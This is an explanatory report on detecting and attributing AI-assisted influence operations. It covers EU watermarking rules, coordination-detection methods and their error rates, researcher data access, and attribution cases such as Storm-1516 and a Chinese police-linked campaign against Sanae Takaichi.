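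The legal value of signing the Code is unclear. The European Commission calls it a "legally certain pathway" to demonstrating compliance, but the regulation passed in July states that such codes have limited legal effect and that following one does not create a presumption that a company has complied.

Two exceptions matter for influence operations. The Code requires marks only on text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*. The threshold makes sense because watermarks work poorly on short text, but it excludes most social media posts and comments. The duty to disclose AI text also does not apply if someone has genuinely reviewed the text and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. An outlet that accepted and edited an article by one of the Iranian operation's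 seven invented journalists might therefore not have to label it as AI-generated.

### Operators who ignore the law

People who forge government documents will not obey a regulation that requires them to label their deepfakes. The regulation could add a penalty once investigators have identified an operator whom European authorities can punish, but it won't help identify anyone.

The duty on AI companies is more promising because it doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. Anyone who uses a marked model gets marked text, and has to notice the mark and do extra work to remove it. Many operators are careless enough to get caught this way. CopyCop's operators published a model's checklist of the instructions they had given it, and Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT to write reports on their secret work.

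Watermarks and signed records would still have missed much of the material in the 2026 campaigns. A text watermark would probably not have exposed Bogus Bylines, even though its operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles, which seem ideal for watermarking. The operators appeared to be in Iran, where ChatGPT's text carries no mark by default, and the editors who received the articles would have had no general access to the detector. Dark Clark's most successful deception was an email to schools, and real researchers wrote much of its other material. Each of the four hundred letters to the ministry might be too short for a detector to identify a watermark, although a detector that pooled them could find a pattern.

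Watermarks and signed records are more promising for pictures than for text. The Data Center Bandwagon operators asked ChatGPT for comic strips about electricity prices, and pictures made with ChatGPT now carry two marks that anyone can check for on OpenAI's website. Finding these marks would still not be enough to expose a campaign, because many real campaigners against data centres also use ChatGPT to make cartoons.

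The laws will probably push determined operators towards open-weight models, human rewriting or companies that ignore the rules. This makes their campaigns more expensive or laborious, because they have to run altered open-weight models on their own or rented computers, and rewriting by hand brings back some of the labour that AI had saved. When operators don't try to avoid marks, investigators can use a mark to identify which company to ask for records, which may also show what else the same account was doing.

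## Finding accounts and websites that act together

Rewording a post can remove most signs that a machine wrote it, but somebody still has to publish it from an account at a particular time, often with a link or a hashtag. A campaign posing as a crowd has to do this many times, and its accounts can resemble one another even if each looks ordinary on its own. Twitter users often change their usernames, for example, but in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) found 23 accounts that took the same username within five days, possibly to preserve a persona that people had reported for abuse.

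Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is when accounts or websites act together while pretending to be independent. Outsiders can often measure whether accounts act together but can seldom check whether they are pretending, so most detection methods identify only the coordination.

Searching for automated accounts would miss many coordinated groups. Pacheco and colleagues used software to estimate how automated the accounts in three of their datasets looked. In two of the three, most of the coordinated accounts looked human.

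### From shared traces to clusters

The standard method starts from a guess about what the accounts may be doing in common, such as promoting the same website. The investigator then

1. records each account's traces, such as its links, hashtags, phrases or posting times;
2. drops accounts with too few traces to judge;
3. gives less weight to traces that many accounts share, since it isn't suspicious for two people to mention the same celebrity;
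4. calculates how similar each pair of accounts is;
5. keeps only the strongest ties;
6. groups the accounts that are still connected, and reads what they posted.

A common weight is log(N ÷ n), where N is the number of accounts in the data and n is the number that used the item. Suppose an investigator has collected posts about the milk story from 1,000 accounts and compares three of those accounts.

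| Item | Accounts that used it | Weight | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hashtag #milk | 500 | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A link to the false story | 10 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The phrase "white poison" | 10 | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| A link to a cheese recipe | 10 | 2 | No | No | Yes |

The usual measure of similarity multiplies the two accounts' weights for each item, adds up the results, and divides by the size of each account's full list:

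similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Anna and Ben share the hashtag and the link to the story, so their similarity is

(0.3² + 2²) ÷ (√(0.3² + 2² + 2²) × √(0.3² + 2²)) ≈ 0.71

Ben and Carla share only the hashtag and score 0.02, as do Anna and Carla. If every item had counted equally, Ben and Carla would have scored 0.50, because each used two items and they had one in common. The investigator keeps only the tie between Anna and Ben.

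One shared link is weak evidence of coordination, and Pacheco and colleagues would have excluded all three accounts at the start. In their study of posts about Syria's White Helmets, for instance, they required at least ten retweets from each account. They then kept only the top 0.5% of ties between accounts, which left one group spreading messages against the White Helmets and another spreading messages in their favour.

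A percentage rule like this always keeps some ties, even in data that contain no campaign. Pacheco and colleagues suggested a better test for future work, which is to shuffle the data many times, assigning each item to random accounts, and count how often a tie as strong as the real one appears by chance.

### Seventy newsrooms and one agency

Investigators can compare websites in the same way. LKM Company, the French advertising agency that Anthropic exposed, ran about 70 websites made to look like independent local newsrooms. Each site had its own invented reporters and a matching account on X. More than 250 other X accounts commented on the articles and shared them. Most of these accounts were opened in June and July 2025, the same period as the websites, and many used AI-generated profile photos.

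The sites published at least 8,913 articles, or about 127 each. In every request to Claude, LKM asked for the same layout, exact character limits, and three or four links to other articles on the same site. These links would help the site rise in search results. LKM also added politics to stories that had none and moved stories to unrelated parts of the world without their original context.

Anthropic said the network focused heavily on the Democratic Republic of Congo, although only 318 of the articles, under 4%, were about the country. The followers of the X accounts are better evidence of this focus. In the network's first weeks, the vast majority of the fake personas following those accounts had ties to Congo, and for a time the Congolese news page was the operation's most popular account.

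On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, adjusting the tone for each region. Many X accounts shared the links at the same time.

A reader who followed several of the sites could have noticed the matching articles, and a technical investigator could have found the shared hosting and similar registration dates. But only Anthropic could see that the articles came from a single Claude account. Anthropic published an identifier shared by the sites' hosting, which other companies can use to search for more such sites.

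### How unlikely is three minutes?

Suppose that five of the sites each publish one article a day, at a random moment. (Anthropic did not publish the real number, so five is only an illustration.) Three minutes is 1/480 of a day. Any of the five can publish first, and each of the other four must then follow within three minutes, so the probability that all five coincide on a given day is

5 × (1/480)⁴ ≈ 1 in 10.6 billion

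At that rate it would happen about once in ten billion days, or 29 million years.

The calculation makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. It assumes that the investigator picked the five sites beforehand, but investigators search the whole network for a match. Seventy sites contain about 12.1 million different groups of five, so some group would coincide by chance about once every 880 days. If every site published ten articles a day, there would be more than a hundred such coincidences daily, counting overlapping groups. For busy websites, publication times alone are therefore weak evidence, and it matters a great deal that LKM's articles covered the same subject in nearly the same words.

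Even matching articles can have an innocent explanation, because real newsrooms don't publish at random moments. If a minister resigns at noon, every news site in the country will have the story within minutes. Many also print reports from the same news agency. Suppose that an agency sends out one major report a day, and that each of five honest local papers has an even chance of publishing it automatically within three minutes. All five will do so with a probability of

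(1/2)⁵ = 1/32

or about once a month. Their articles will be almost identical too, since all five are printing the agency's text.

An investigator therefore needs to check whether the sites had a common source, and how often genuine outlets publish similar news at nearly the same time. In LKM's case, the invented reporters, the shared hosting and above all the single Claude account rule out a coincidence among honest newsrooms. The timing adds little to that evidence, and on their own the three minutes would have justified further investigation but not an accusation.

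Pacheco and colleagues met the same problem when they linked accounts that tweeted in the same half-hour periods to find groups promoting cryptocurrencies. Only a small percentage of the links were related to cryptocurrency. Some of the densest clusters were spam or advertising, which was coordinated but not the fraud they were looking for.

### Campaigns that never repeat themselves

Researchers built most of these methods to catch copied text, shared links and simultaneous posts. A language model can word every post differently, so researchers need to know which methods still work. This is hard to test on a real platform because nobody has a complete list of the campaigns on it.

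In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) got around this by inventing campaigns and adding them to real data. They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels posted on Telegram, a messaging app, between March and August 2025. The channels covered the wars involving Israel, Gaza and Iran. They then had a language model write posts for 5, 10 or 20 imaginary channels and added the posts to their copy of the data, without posting anything on Telegram.

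Each imaginary channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four promoting a fictional claim, for example that a made-up relief group had diverted aid convoys. The 20 varieties of campaign differed in wording, language, timing and use of links, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis generated each one three times.

Each detector's score is the probability that it would rank a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

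| What the detector compares | Where it did well | Where it did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts: 1.00 | Paraphrased posts: 0.36–0.53 |
| Links | Posts sharing a link: 1.00 | Posts without one: no better than guessing |
| Timing | Posts within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | Paraphrases that named an invented organisation: 0.86–0.93 | Only five channels: 0.63 |
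| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One campaign post a day: 0.87–0.94 |

The last detector uses a model that turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers even if one is in English and the other in Russian. It found bilingual campaigns as easily as those in one language.

Despite this detector's score of 0.87, an analyst who checked the ten channels it ranked highest would have found at most one from a quiet campaign. Some real channels repeat the same agencies and state media so closely that they look more coordinated than the campaign does. To catch eight of the ten channels in the hardest campaign, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real channels, or roughly 30, so only about one flag in five was correct.

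These errors fell unevenly across political groups. In the hardest campaign, the detector wrongly flagged 30% of channels offering "alternative" views of geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. The detector that compared wording made different mistakes, wrongly flagging five of the eight Israeli channels during the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel. Eight channels are too few to give a reliable error rate, but a platform that suspended channels on such evidence would punish some political communities much more than others.

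### Inside the simulated Telegram

The same researchers also built a simulated version of the platform. A language model ran 100 channels, each based on a real channel's earlier posts and habits, with real messages from official bodies and state media supplied as news. The researchers did not tell the model that a war had started in June. On the war's first day, coverage of the conflict still more than doubled on the simulated channels, compared with a more than tenfold rise on the real ones.

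When Antonakaki and Ioannidis added campaigns to this simulation, every detector failed. The one that compared meaning scored about 0.6 on a kind of campaign it had detected perfectly in the real data. The main reason was that the ordinary simulated channels, all generated by one model responding to the same news, were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real channels, which made the whole platform look like one large campaign.

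This failure is therefore poor evidence about Telegram as it is now. Antonakaki and Ioannidis take it as a warning that if enough ordinary people write with AI in the future, their posts might become more alike and campaigns might stop standing out. The simulation can't show whether that is already happening.

In the simulation, when ordinary channels could see a campaign's posts, between 10 and 15 of them repeated its claims in their own words. The detectors then flagged many of these channels as members of the campaign. In each test with paraphrased posts, the detector that compared meaning flagged 11 of the 15, but it also flagged more than half of all ordinary channels. Outside a simulation, a detector could wrongly flag the friend who forwarded the milk story in good faith.

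### Evidence from real accounts

In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) studied how the behavior of real Twitter accounts changes over time. They wrote each account's history as a string of letters, such as T for a post, r for a retweet and p for a reply. They then cut the string at long pauses and measured how much each burst of activity differed from the one before.

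Most people change their habits a little over time. Some automated accounts hardly change, while others change abruptly, perhaps because an operator has given them a new purpose. Accounts in the same campaign tend to change by similar amounts, and a classifier can learn that pattern even if the accounts never post the same words.

The researchers compared this method with three older ones on 32 campaigns that Twitter had exposed. They scored each method by F1, which is high only if a detector catches most of a campaign's accounts and wrongly flags few others.

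| Method | Average F1 score on 32 campaigns | F1 score on a ChatGPT botnet |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in behaviour | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Simultaneous activity | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Shared hashtags | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Shared retweets | 0.53 | 0.99 |

The botnet in the last column was a group of 1,140 automated accounts that used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency scams and other harmful content. Two of the older methods did better than the new one on this botnet because, even with automated writing, the accounts still kept promoting one another's posts and followed a schedule unlike that of real people.

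The new method would probably perform worse on a real platform than it did on the 32 campaigns. Ariyarathne and colleagues trained the classifier on known members of those campaigns and tested it on equal numbers of campaign accounts and ordinary ones. Campaign accounts are rare on a real platform, so a much larger share of the accounts it flagged would be ordinary ones. The method looks most useful for finding the remaining members of a campaign that investigators have already partly exposed.

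*Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined 27,270 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for signs that one person was running several of them. The signs were copied posts, matching activity times, numbered versions of the same name, and agents replying to themselves. The paper found at least one sign for 3,734 agents (13.7%), but three or more for only 20. People on Moltbook have little reason to hide that their accounts are automated, so a covert campaign would probably take more care to avoid these signs.

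The real cases are more encouraging for investigators than the invented Telegram campaigns, but investigators can test their methods only on accounts that someone has already caught, and careless operators are easier to catch. The AI swarms that some researchers expect would presumably be harder to find than the ChatGPT botnet. The invented campaigns, however, lacked much of the evidence that exposes real ones, because invented channels have no registration records or staff.

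In the Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, the campaign group Global Witness was the target of a smear campaign and linked at least ten of the fake Twitter accounts involved to a communications agency in Kinshasa. Some of the accounts were opened within minutes of one another, using stock photographs and email addresses connected to the agency, which rewording the posts would not have hidden.

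### Activists and fans

People with sincere opinions often coordinate. In tweets from 22 October 2018, about two weeks before the US midterm elections, the largest cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found contained 404 accounts calling for stricter gun control. They all posted through Backfire Trump, an app that sent President Trump a message whenever somebody died from gun violence. The posts were automated and coordinated, and some of their claims did not match the records of an organisation that tracks shootings. But if the people behind the accounts were real and had chosen to use the app, they were activists rather than a fake crowd.

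Fans can look just as suspicious. If 5,000 admirers of a singer agree to post the same hashtag when a new song comes out, their posts will match in content and timing. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* that viral trends and memes can lead people to act alike even without any agreement. The share buttons on news websites have a similar effect, because they fill in the same message for everyone who clicks.

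Pacheco and colleagues reduce such errors by requiring more evidence from each account or by combining traces. For example, they counted two accounts as connected if both had used the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. This rule excludes people who merely clicked the same share button, but it would still have included the users of the gun-control app, who were coordinated.

The agriculture ministry would face this problem if a farmers' union gave 300 members a template letter about milk inspections. A detector that compared wording would flag the farmers' letters and miss the 400 fake ones, which are all worded differently. A detector that compared meaning might flag both groups. The ministry would learn more by checking whether the people who signed the letters exist.

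Finding a cluster also does not show that it had any effect. Di Marco and colleagues found that coordinated accounts had limited influence on how tweets spread during the 2019 British general election. They could not tell whether those accounts were fake. In data on state-backed campaigns that a platform had already exposed, influence varied widely. Only some campaigns were about as well placed to spread messages as the best-connected accounts in the network.

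### Who can see the data

Social media companies hold much of the information that would distinguish a group of real fans from a group of fake accounts, such as which accounts share a device or a phone number. Outsiders rely mostly on public posts, and they have lost some of their access even to those. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The 2026 study by Ariyarathne and colleagues used data from before Twitter became X.

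After gathering evidence for a year, a British taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers to accessing social media data, according to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026). Boutopoulou was the lead author of the taskforce's report.

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring companies to give researchers access to data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to the roughly 25 online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that researchers must first consider whether public data would be enough, and that they request public data directly from the company. For data that are not public, they must apply through a national regulator, which checks their credentials and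 their project. In both cases the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to elections.

Researchers have had a right to public data since 2023, but companies have not always respected it. The European Commission decided that X had broken the rule by restricting who was eligible, delaying reviews, setting tight quotas and blocking researchers from collecting posts automatically. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that the decision also bars platforms from using high prices to keep researchers out, or from rejecting them because of where they work. X had until mid-April 2026 to submit a plan for fixing this.

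Access to non-public data has started slowly. National regulators began assessing the first applications on 29 October 2025, according to Medienrat (2025), the media regulator for Belgium's German-speaking community. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that the Commission and the regulators were still meeting the platforms on 19 May 2026 to help launch the first requests. At this pace, researchers could use the data to study past misinformation campaigns and test detectors, but not to expose a current one before people vote, because an election campaign may last only a few weeks.

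The rules now also apply to an AI company. Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that the EU has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, because it can search the web and the law has no separate category for AI services. Researchers might eventually be able to request data from the AI service used to write a campaign's posts, as well as from the platforms that carried them, though it is unclear how far a designation based on web search would extend to ChatGPT's other uses.

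## Identifying who runs and pays for a campaign

Even if a platform could prove that forty accounts had pushed the milk story together, it might not know who ran them. Investigators have to connect the accounts to a person or an organisation to name the operator, and they usually need evidence of a payment, a contract or an instruction to name the sponsor.

### Three kinds of evidence and who holds them

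*Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) divides the evidence into three kinds. Technical evidence consists of traces in digital systems, such as a server's address or a website's registration details. Behavioural evidence concerns how the campaign works, including when its accounts post and which methods they repeat. Contextual evidence comes from the content and the political situation, including who would gain from the campaign. Microsoft's *MTAC Attribution Model for Influence* (2024) drew on Pamment and Smith's work.

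In the milk story, an investigator might find that the fake news site shares a server with an earlier campaign, that the accounts post during office hours in a neighbouring country, and that the country exports milk. Pamment and Smith consider contextual evidence the hardest to study, because it depends on interpretation. They also warn that asking who benefits can mislead, since operators can make a campaign look like somebody else's.

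| Who holds evidence | What they can see | What they often lack |
|---|---|---|
| Social media companies | Login addresses, account registration details, private groups | Activity on other platforms |
| AI companies | Prompts, drafts and documents that users paste in | Anything the operator makes with another company's model |
| Domain registries and hosting companies | When somebody registered a website, and which server it uses | The owner's real name, if the customer hid it |
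| Banks and payment companies | Who paid whom | A reason to connect a payment with a campaign |
| Intelligence services | Intercepted messages, informants, company data obtained by warrant | Freedom to publish what they know |
| Journalists and researchers | Public posts, leaked documents, interviews | Private account data |

*Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) tested the framework on campaigns about Ukraine. It concluded that financial records often give the strongest indication of who controls an operation but are the hardest to obtain, because investigators usually need help from a company or the police.

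Since nobody holds all the evidence, outsiders often repeat conclusions they can't check. Of 59 reports that Pamment and Smith reviewed, only 19 made their own attribution. Another 26 repeated someone else's attribution, ten added evidence to one, and four named nobody. Three reports that blame the same government may therefore all depend on one social media company's finding. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, once acknowledged it could not verify a platform's claim that Russian military intelligence had run a set of accounts.

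Governments rarely publish their evidence either. The US special counsel's report on Russian interference in 2016 was unusually detailed, but the public version blacks out 46% of the section on influence operations.

Public technical evidence of who runs a campaign is often weak. Smith and colleagues examined the website of the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a supposed human rights group that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. The site's owner had registered it as a "private person" with a cheap Russian company and used a free security certificate that requires no identity check. The site shared a server address with about 1,700 others. Many harmless sites fit the same description, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that none of these details proves a link to a state.

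Other technical matches are much stronger evidence of who runs a site. When the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked for copies of the outlets' sites at new addresses. They counted a site only if it matched the originals in at least two ways, such as using the same server and the same Google Analytics code. That code sends a site's visitor statistics to a particular account, so someone without access to the account has little reason to use it.

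### How the EU links channels to states

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, has a standard method for sorting websites and social media accounts by how closely they are connected to a foreign state. The EEAS's *Inside the infrastructure of Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) operations* calls this method the FIMI Exposure Matrix. In its latest annual report, the EEAS (2026) applied the matrix to about 3,000 of the channels that appeared most often in the incidents it detected in 2025.

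Official state channels made up 2.5% of these, and outlets under state control 7%. Another 4.5% were "state-linked", meaning that they hid their connection to a state but analysts had identified it. The remaining 86% were "state-aligned", meaning that they behaved as though they served a state's interests, but the EEAS could not attribute them to one.

Analysts look for connections by mapping which channels took part in the same incidents. A channel that keeps appearing beside Russian state outlets deserves a closer look, but it may belong to a sincere supporter of Russia. The EEAS attributed 29% of its 540 incidents to Russia and 6% to China. It left the other 65% unattributed, even though those incidents showed signs of coordination with channels it had tied to one of the two countries.

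The EEAS also groups incidents that share tools, methods and resources into an "information manipulation set". Analysts can then study a set as the work of one presumed actor before they know who that actor is.

### Combining the clues

Investigators can calculate how much a clue should change their minds about a suspect by dividing the probability of finding the clue if the suspect is responsible by the probability of finding it if somebody else is. They then multiply their starting odds that the suspect is responsible by this ratio for each clue to get the new odds.

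Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investigator starts with odds of 1:4 (a 20% probability) that state A is behind the milk story. The accounts post during A's office hours, which is three times as likely if A is responsible as if it isn't. The story contains a phrase that looks like a translation from A's language, which is twice as likely. The fake news site also uses a server from one of A's earlier campaigns, which is 20 times as likely.

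| What the investigator assumes | Calculation | Odds that A is responsible | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three clues are genuine | ¼ × 3 × 2 × 20 | 30:1 | 97% |
| Somebody could have planted the posting times and the phrase | ¼ × 20 | 5:1 | 83% |
| In addition, the server belongs to a contractor with several clients | ¼ × 2 | 1:2 | 33% |

In the second row, the investigator drops the first two clues because an impostor trying to frame A would have been just as likely to leave them. In the third row, the server's ratio falls from 20 to 2 because the contractor's other clients could have used it too. The three clues are the same as before, but the investigator now concludes that A is probably not responsible, rather than almost certainly responsible.

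A network that promotes one campaign may also work for other customers. The EEAS found one network of automated accounts on X that promoted material from both Operation Overload, a Russia-aligned operation that makes fake news videos, and the pro-Chinese Spamouflage. Few other accounts shared either operation's posts, so the EEAS concluded that different customers had probably hired the same network. An investigator who assumed the network worked only for Russia would have wrongly attributed Spamouflage's posts to Russia.

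Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the clues are independent. If the operators live in country A, they will keep its office hours and make mistakes typical of its language, so counting both clues in full exaggerates the evidence. They might also work for a private firm there, with no government involvement.

Smith and colleagues recommend at least two independent kinds of evidence before claiming high confidence, but their main example falls somewhat short of this. They concluded with high confidence that Russia had at least informally supported, and perhaps coordinated, a campaign about corruption in Ukraine. One reason was that the campaign's messages resembled Russian propaganda. But the analysts who assembled the data had selected incidents partly for that resemblance, so it should have counted for little. The coordinated posting and instructions from a group calling itself the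 "Digital Army of Russia" were better evidence.

Words for confidence can also cause confusion because their meanings vary. On the British government's scale, "highly likely" means 80–90% and "unlikely" means 25–35%, which would cover the last two rows of the table. But "high confidence" means 60–79% on two of the scales that Smith and colleagues compare, and at least 80% in their own assessment of the corruption campaign.

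### The accounts that praised Linda Reynolds

In August 2024, at least 37 accounts on X posted similar messages over several hours supporting Linda Reynolds, a former Australian defence minister who was suing a former member of her staff for defamation. *Generative AI Will Increase Misinformation About Disinformation* (Thomas, 2024), published in Lawfare, recounts that this was probably a commercial network of AI accounts, which many Australians mistook for a political operation.

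Hardly anybody saw the original posts, but screenshots reached hundreds of thousands of people. Many people who shared them speculated that Reynolds had paid for the accounts, which her spokesperson denied. News reports suggested that a foreign actor was responsible, and her lawyer told the court that foreign states might be targeting her.

Thomas, an analyst at the Centre for Information Resilience, looked at the accounts' other posts. They commented on news from Australia, Canada and the United States, and supported both sides of politics. One account might pose as a woman from Los Angeles in one post and as a Canadian in the next. Many followed accounts about cryptocurrency and marketing. Thomas thought the owner was probably using AI-written posts to make the accounts look real before selling them to people who wanted fake followers. A single person could have run the whole network.

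Thomas could not prove the commercial motive, but nothing about the accounts suggested that a state was behind them. A seller of fake followers would be about as likely as a government to produce a burst of similar AI-written posts, so that clue has a likelihood ratio close to one. The starting odds of state involvement were also very low, because covert state operations are a tiny share of the activity on any platform.

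People blamed Reynolds because Reynolds seemed to benefit. Thomas points out that, by the same reasoning, the managers of Los Angeles's animal services were equally suspect, because the accounts had posted about them too.

### What AI companies can see

Thomas had only public posts, whereas an AI company can see material that operators never intended to publish. OpenAI, for example, found accounts being used to write emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The users worked mainland Chinese office hours and typed in simplified characters, which are usual in mainland China, whereas Hong Kong normally uses traditional ones. These clues suggested where the users were, but not who employed them.

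Drafts can also show what an operator is trying to sell. A user linked to the Russian network Rybar had ChatGPT translate a list of services to offer unnamed clients, such as social media accounts and paid articles in French-language media. Other prompts were about election interference and information campaigns in Africa, with an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year for the most ambitious project. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these proposals, so they don't show that anyone bought the services.

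The Chinese police-linked user behind the campaign against Sanae Takaichi revealed much more. OpenAI still had the user's draft plan from mid-October 2025, which ChatGPT had refused to work on. The plan was to attack Takaichi over immigration, the cost of living, alleged far-right links and American tariffs. The user later wrote a status report on what the user called "cyber special operations". It described a campaign on the same themes and included a hashtag that translates as "right-wing symbiont".

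OpenAI searched the public internet for the hashtag and found a few posts on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, starting in late October. Many of the accounts had opened around then, and they used pictures to attack Takaichi over the far right and tariffs. One X account also linked the campaign to an earlier one. In January it had posted nine replies to the dissident Li Ying, including insults. It then posted nothing until November, when it joined the attacks on Takaichi.

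The draft plan is better evidence than the status report because in it the user described themes that later appeared in the posts OpenAI found. Operators can claim credit for other people's work after the event, as Dark Clark's did. The hashtag is also useful evidence, because it was so rare that few outsiders would have known it. The user's claim that the operation had spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian is weaker, because it matches a 2023 Voice of America report that the user could have read.

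OpenAI described the user as "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". As evidence, it noted that the user had mentioned a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same words appear in the logo of a site that OpenAI linked to Spamouflage in 2024, and in 2023 Meta had attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Outsiders can check the logo and the hashtag, but not who owned the ChatGPT account, because OpenAI did not publish the chats or the account records.

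OpenAI could not verify all of the user's claims either. Only X could confirm whether operators had filed thousands of false complaints against one critic. Other claims concerned offline events, such as operators disguising themselves as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident. The user also reported that 300 people in one province worked on influence operations, which may be an exaggeration.

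None of the posts against Takaichi appeared to come from ChatGPT. The user said teams in the province had experimented with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own computers, where no AI company could observe them. OpenAI could not confirm the user's account.

### Storm-1516 and its alleged sponsors

Attribution can strengthen over time, as it did for Storm-1516, the pro-Russian operation whose French articles contained a model's instructions. Darren Linvill and his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren noticed it in late 2023, when new YouTube channels began posting videos of supposed whistleblowers describing corruption in Ukraine. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), an article from a campaigning news site, reports that Microsoft named the operation in April 2024. Microsoft uses "Storm"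 and a number to label an emerging group. It later renamed the operation Neva Flood, after deciding that a Russian state actor was responsible.

The French agency VIGINUM counted 77 Storm-1516 operations between August 2023 and March 2025. Some of the stories reached millions of views, partly because Western politicians repeated them, according to EDMO's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate*. The EEAS considers Storm-1516 the only operation it mapped that could attract real engagement and enter public debate.

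The first evidence about who runs Storm-1516 came from CopyCop, the network of fake news sites that carries many of its stories. In May, Recorded Future (2024) reported that Russian servers hosted parts of CopyCop. John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia and the reported owner of DCWeekly, said that he also owned the new sites but denied that they belonged to a Russian influence operation. In June, Recorded Future (2024) still only "suspected" Dougan of being one of CopyCop's operators and called the network "likely" to be aligned with the Russian government.

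By September 2025, the assessment was much firmer. Recorded Future (2025) judged that Dougan "very likely" ran the sites with support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a Moscow think tank founded by the nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin, and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. A single "very likely" covered Dougan's role and both sources of support, so readers can't tell whether Recorded Future was equally sure of all three.

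Payment records were some of the most important evidence. *The Washington Post* reviewed more than 150 documents, which showed payments from Yury Khoroshenky, an alleged GRU officer, to Dougan's Moscow bank account starting in April 2022. They also described frequent meetings between the two men and Valery Korovin, the CGE's director. *John Dougan's "Cuban" connection to Valery Korovin and CGE*, by gnidaproject, says its researchers had been "really sceptical" of the CGE's involvement until the newspaper published its findings. Dougan denied the allegations on Russian television.

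If the documents are genuine, they connect an operator with a sponsor far more directly than a shared server could. But the payments began more than a year before the first Storm-1516 operation that VIGINUM counted, so the dates alone do not show which work the payments were for.

Governments have made similar allegations. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) reports that the US Treasury sanctioned the CGE for directing and paying for deepfakes and disinformation about candidates in the 2024 American election. YAC News adds that the Treasury found the GRU had paid the CGE to run an AI server and more than 100 fake news sites. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Ukrainian intelligence names the GRU's Unit 29155 as the source of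 the money. Ukraine has good reasons to watch the GRU closely, but it also has an interest in blaming Russia, with which it is at war. The American and Ukrainian findings may not be independent, because the two governments share intelligence.

| Alleged link | Who makes it | How sure they are |
|---|---|---|
| Dougan runs the fake news sites | Recorded Future | "Very likely" |
| The CGE is responsible for Storm-1516's content | VIGINUM | The US sanctions could indicate this |
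| Khoroshenky finances and coordinates the operation | VIGINUM | He is a "potential" GRU officer whom others have "publicly accused" |
| Khoroshenky is a GRU officer and coordinates the operation | Ukrainian intelligence | States it as fact |
| Unit 29155 paid for servers and AI tools | Ukrainian intelligence | States it as fact |
| Storm-1516 grew out of the Internet Research Agency | Microsoft | "Likely" |
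| The Russian state is responsible for the operation | EEAS | Aligned with Russia but not attributed |

Investigators also disagree about what Storm-1516 includes. The EEAS treats CopyCop as another name for it, whereas YAC News describes Dougan's websites as a separate network that works with it. If they are separate, payments to Dougan are good evidence of who funded the websites but weaker evidence of who funded the videos. NBC News reported that the video team probably works from an office in St Petersburg, and Linvill's group found that the team had repeatedly hired West African migrants living in the city as actors.

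The EU imposed sanctions on Dougan in December 2025 for running fake websites. In the same month, Russia awarded him a state medal, ostensibly for his "fight in the information war", according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*. The medal suggests that the Russian state approved of his work, but not that it ordered it. Three months later, the EEAS still listed Storm-1516 as unattributed. This is consistent with the sanctions, because the EU can sanction one man for his websites without proving who directs the whole operation.

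The EEAS also reports that Storm-1516 increasingly relied on contracted influencers in 2025. Each contract may leave another payment record, and an influencer who falls out with the operators could reveal who paid.

### The 2026 American midterms

Storm-1516 was active again in the fortnight before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. According to YAC News, it released fake videos accusing three Democratic Senate candidates of sexual assault or violence. They were James Talarico in Texas, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Troy Jackson in Maine. The Talarico videos used the name and likeness of a real former pupil. The other videos added synthetic voices to genuine local news broadcasts. The former pupil and both television stations said the claims were false.

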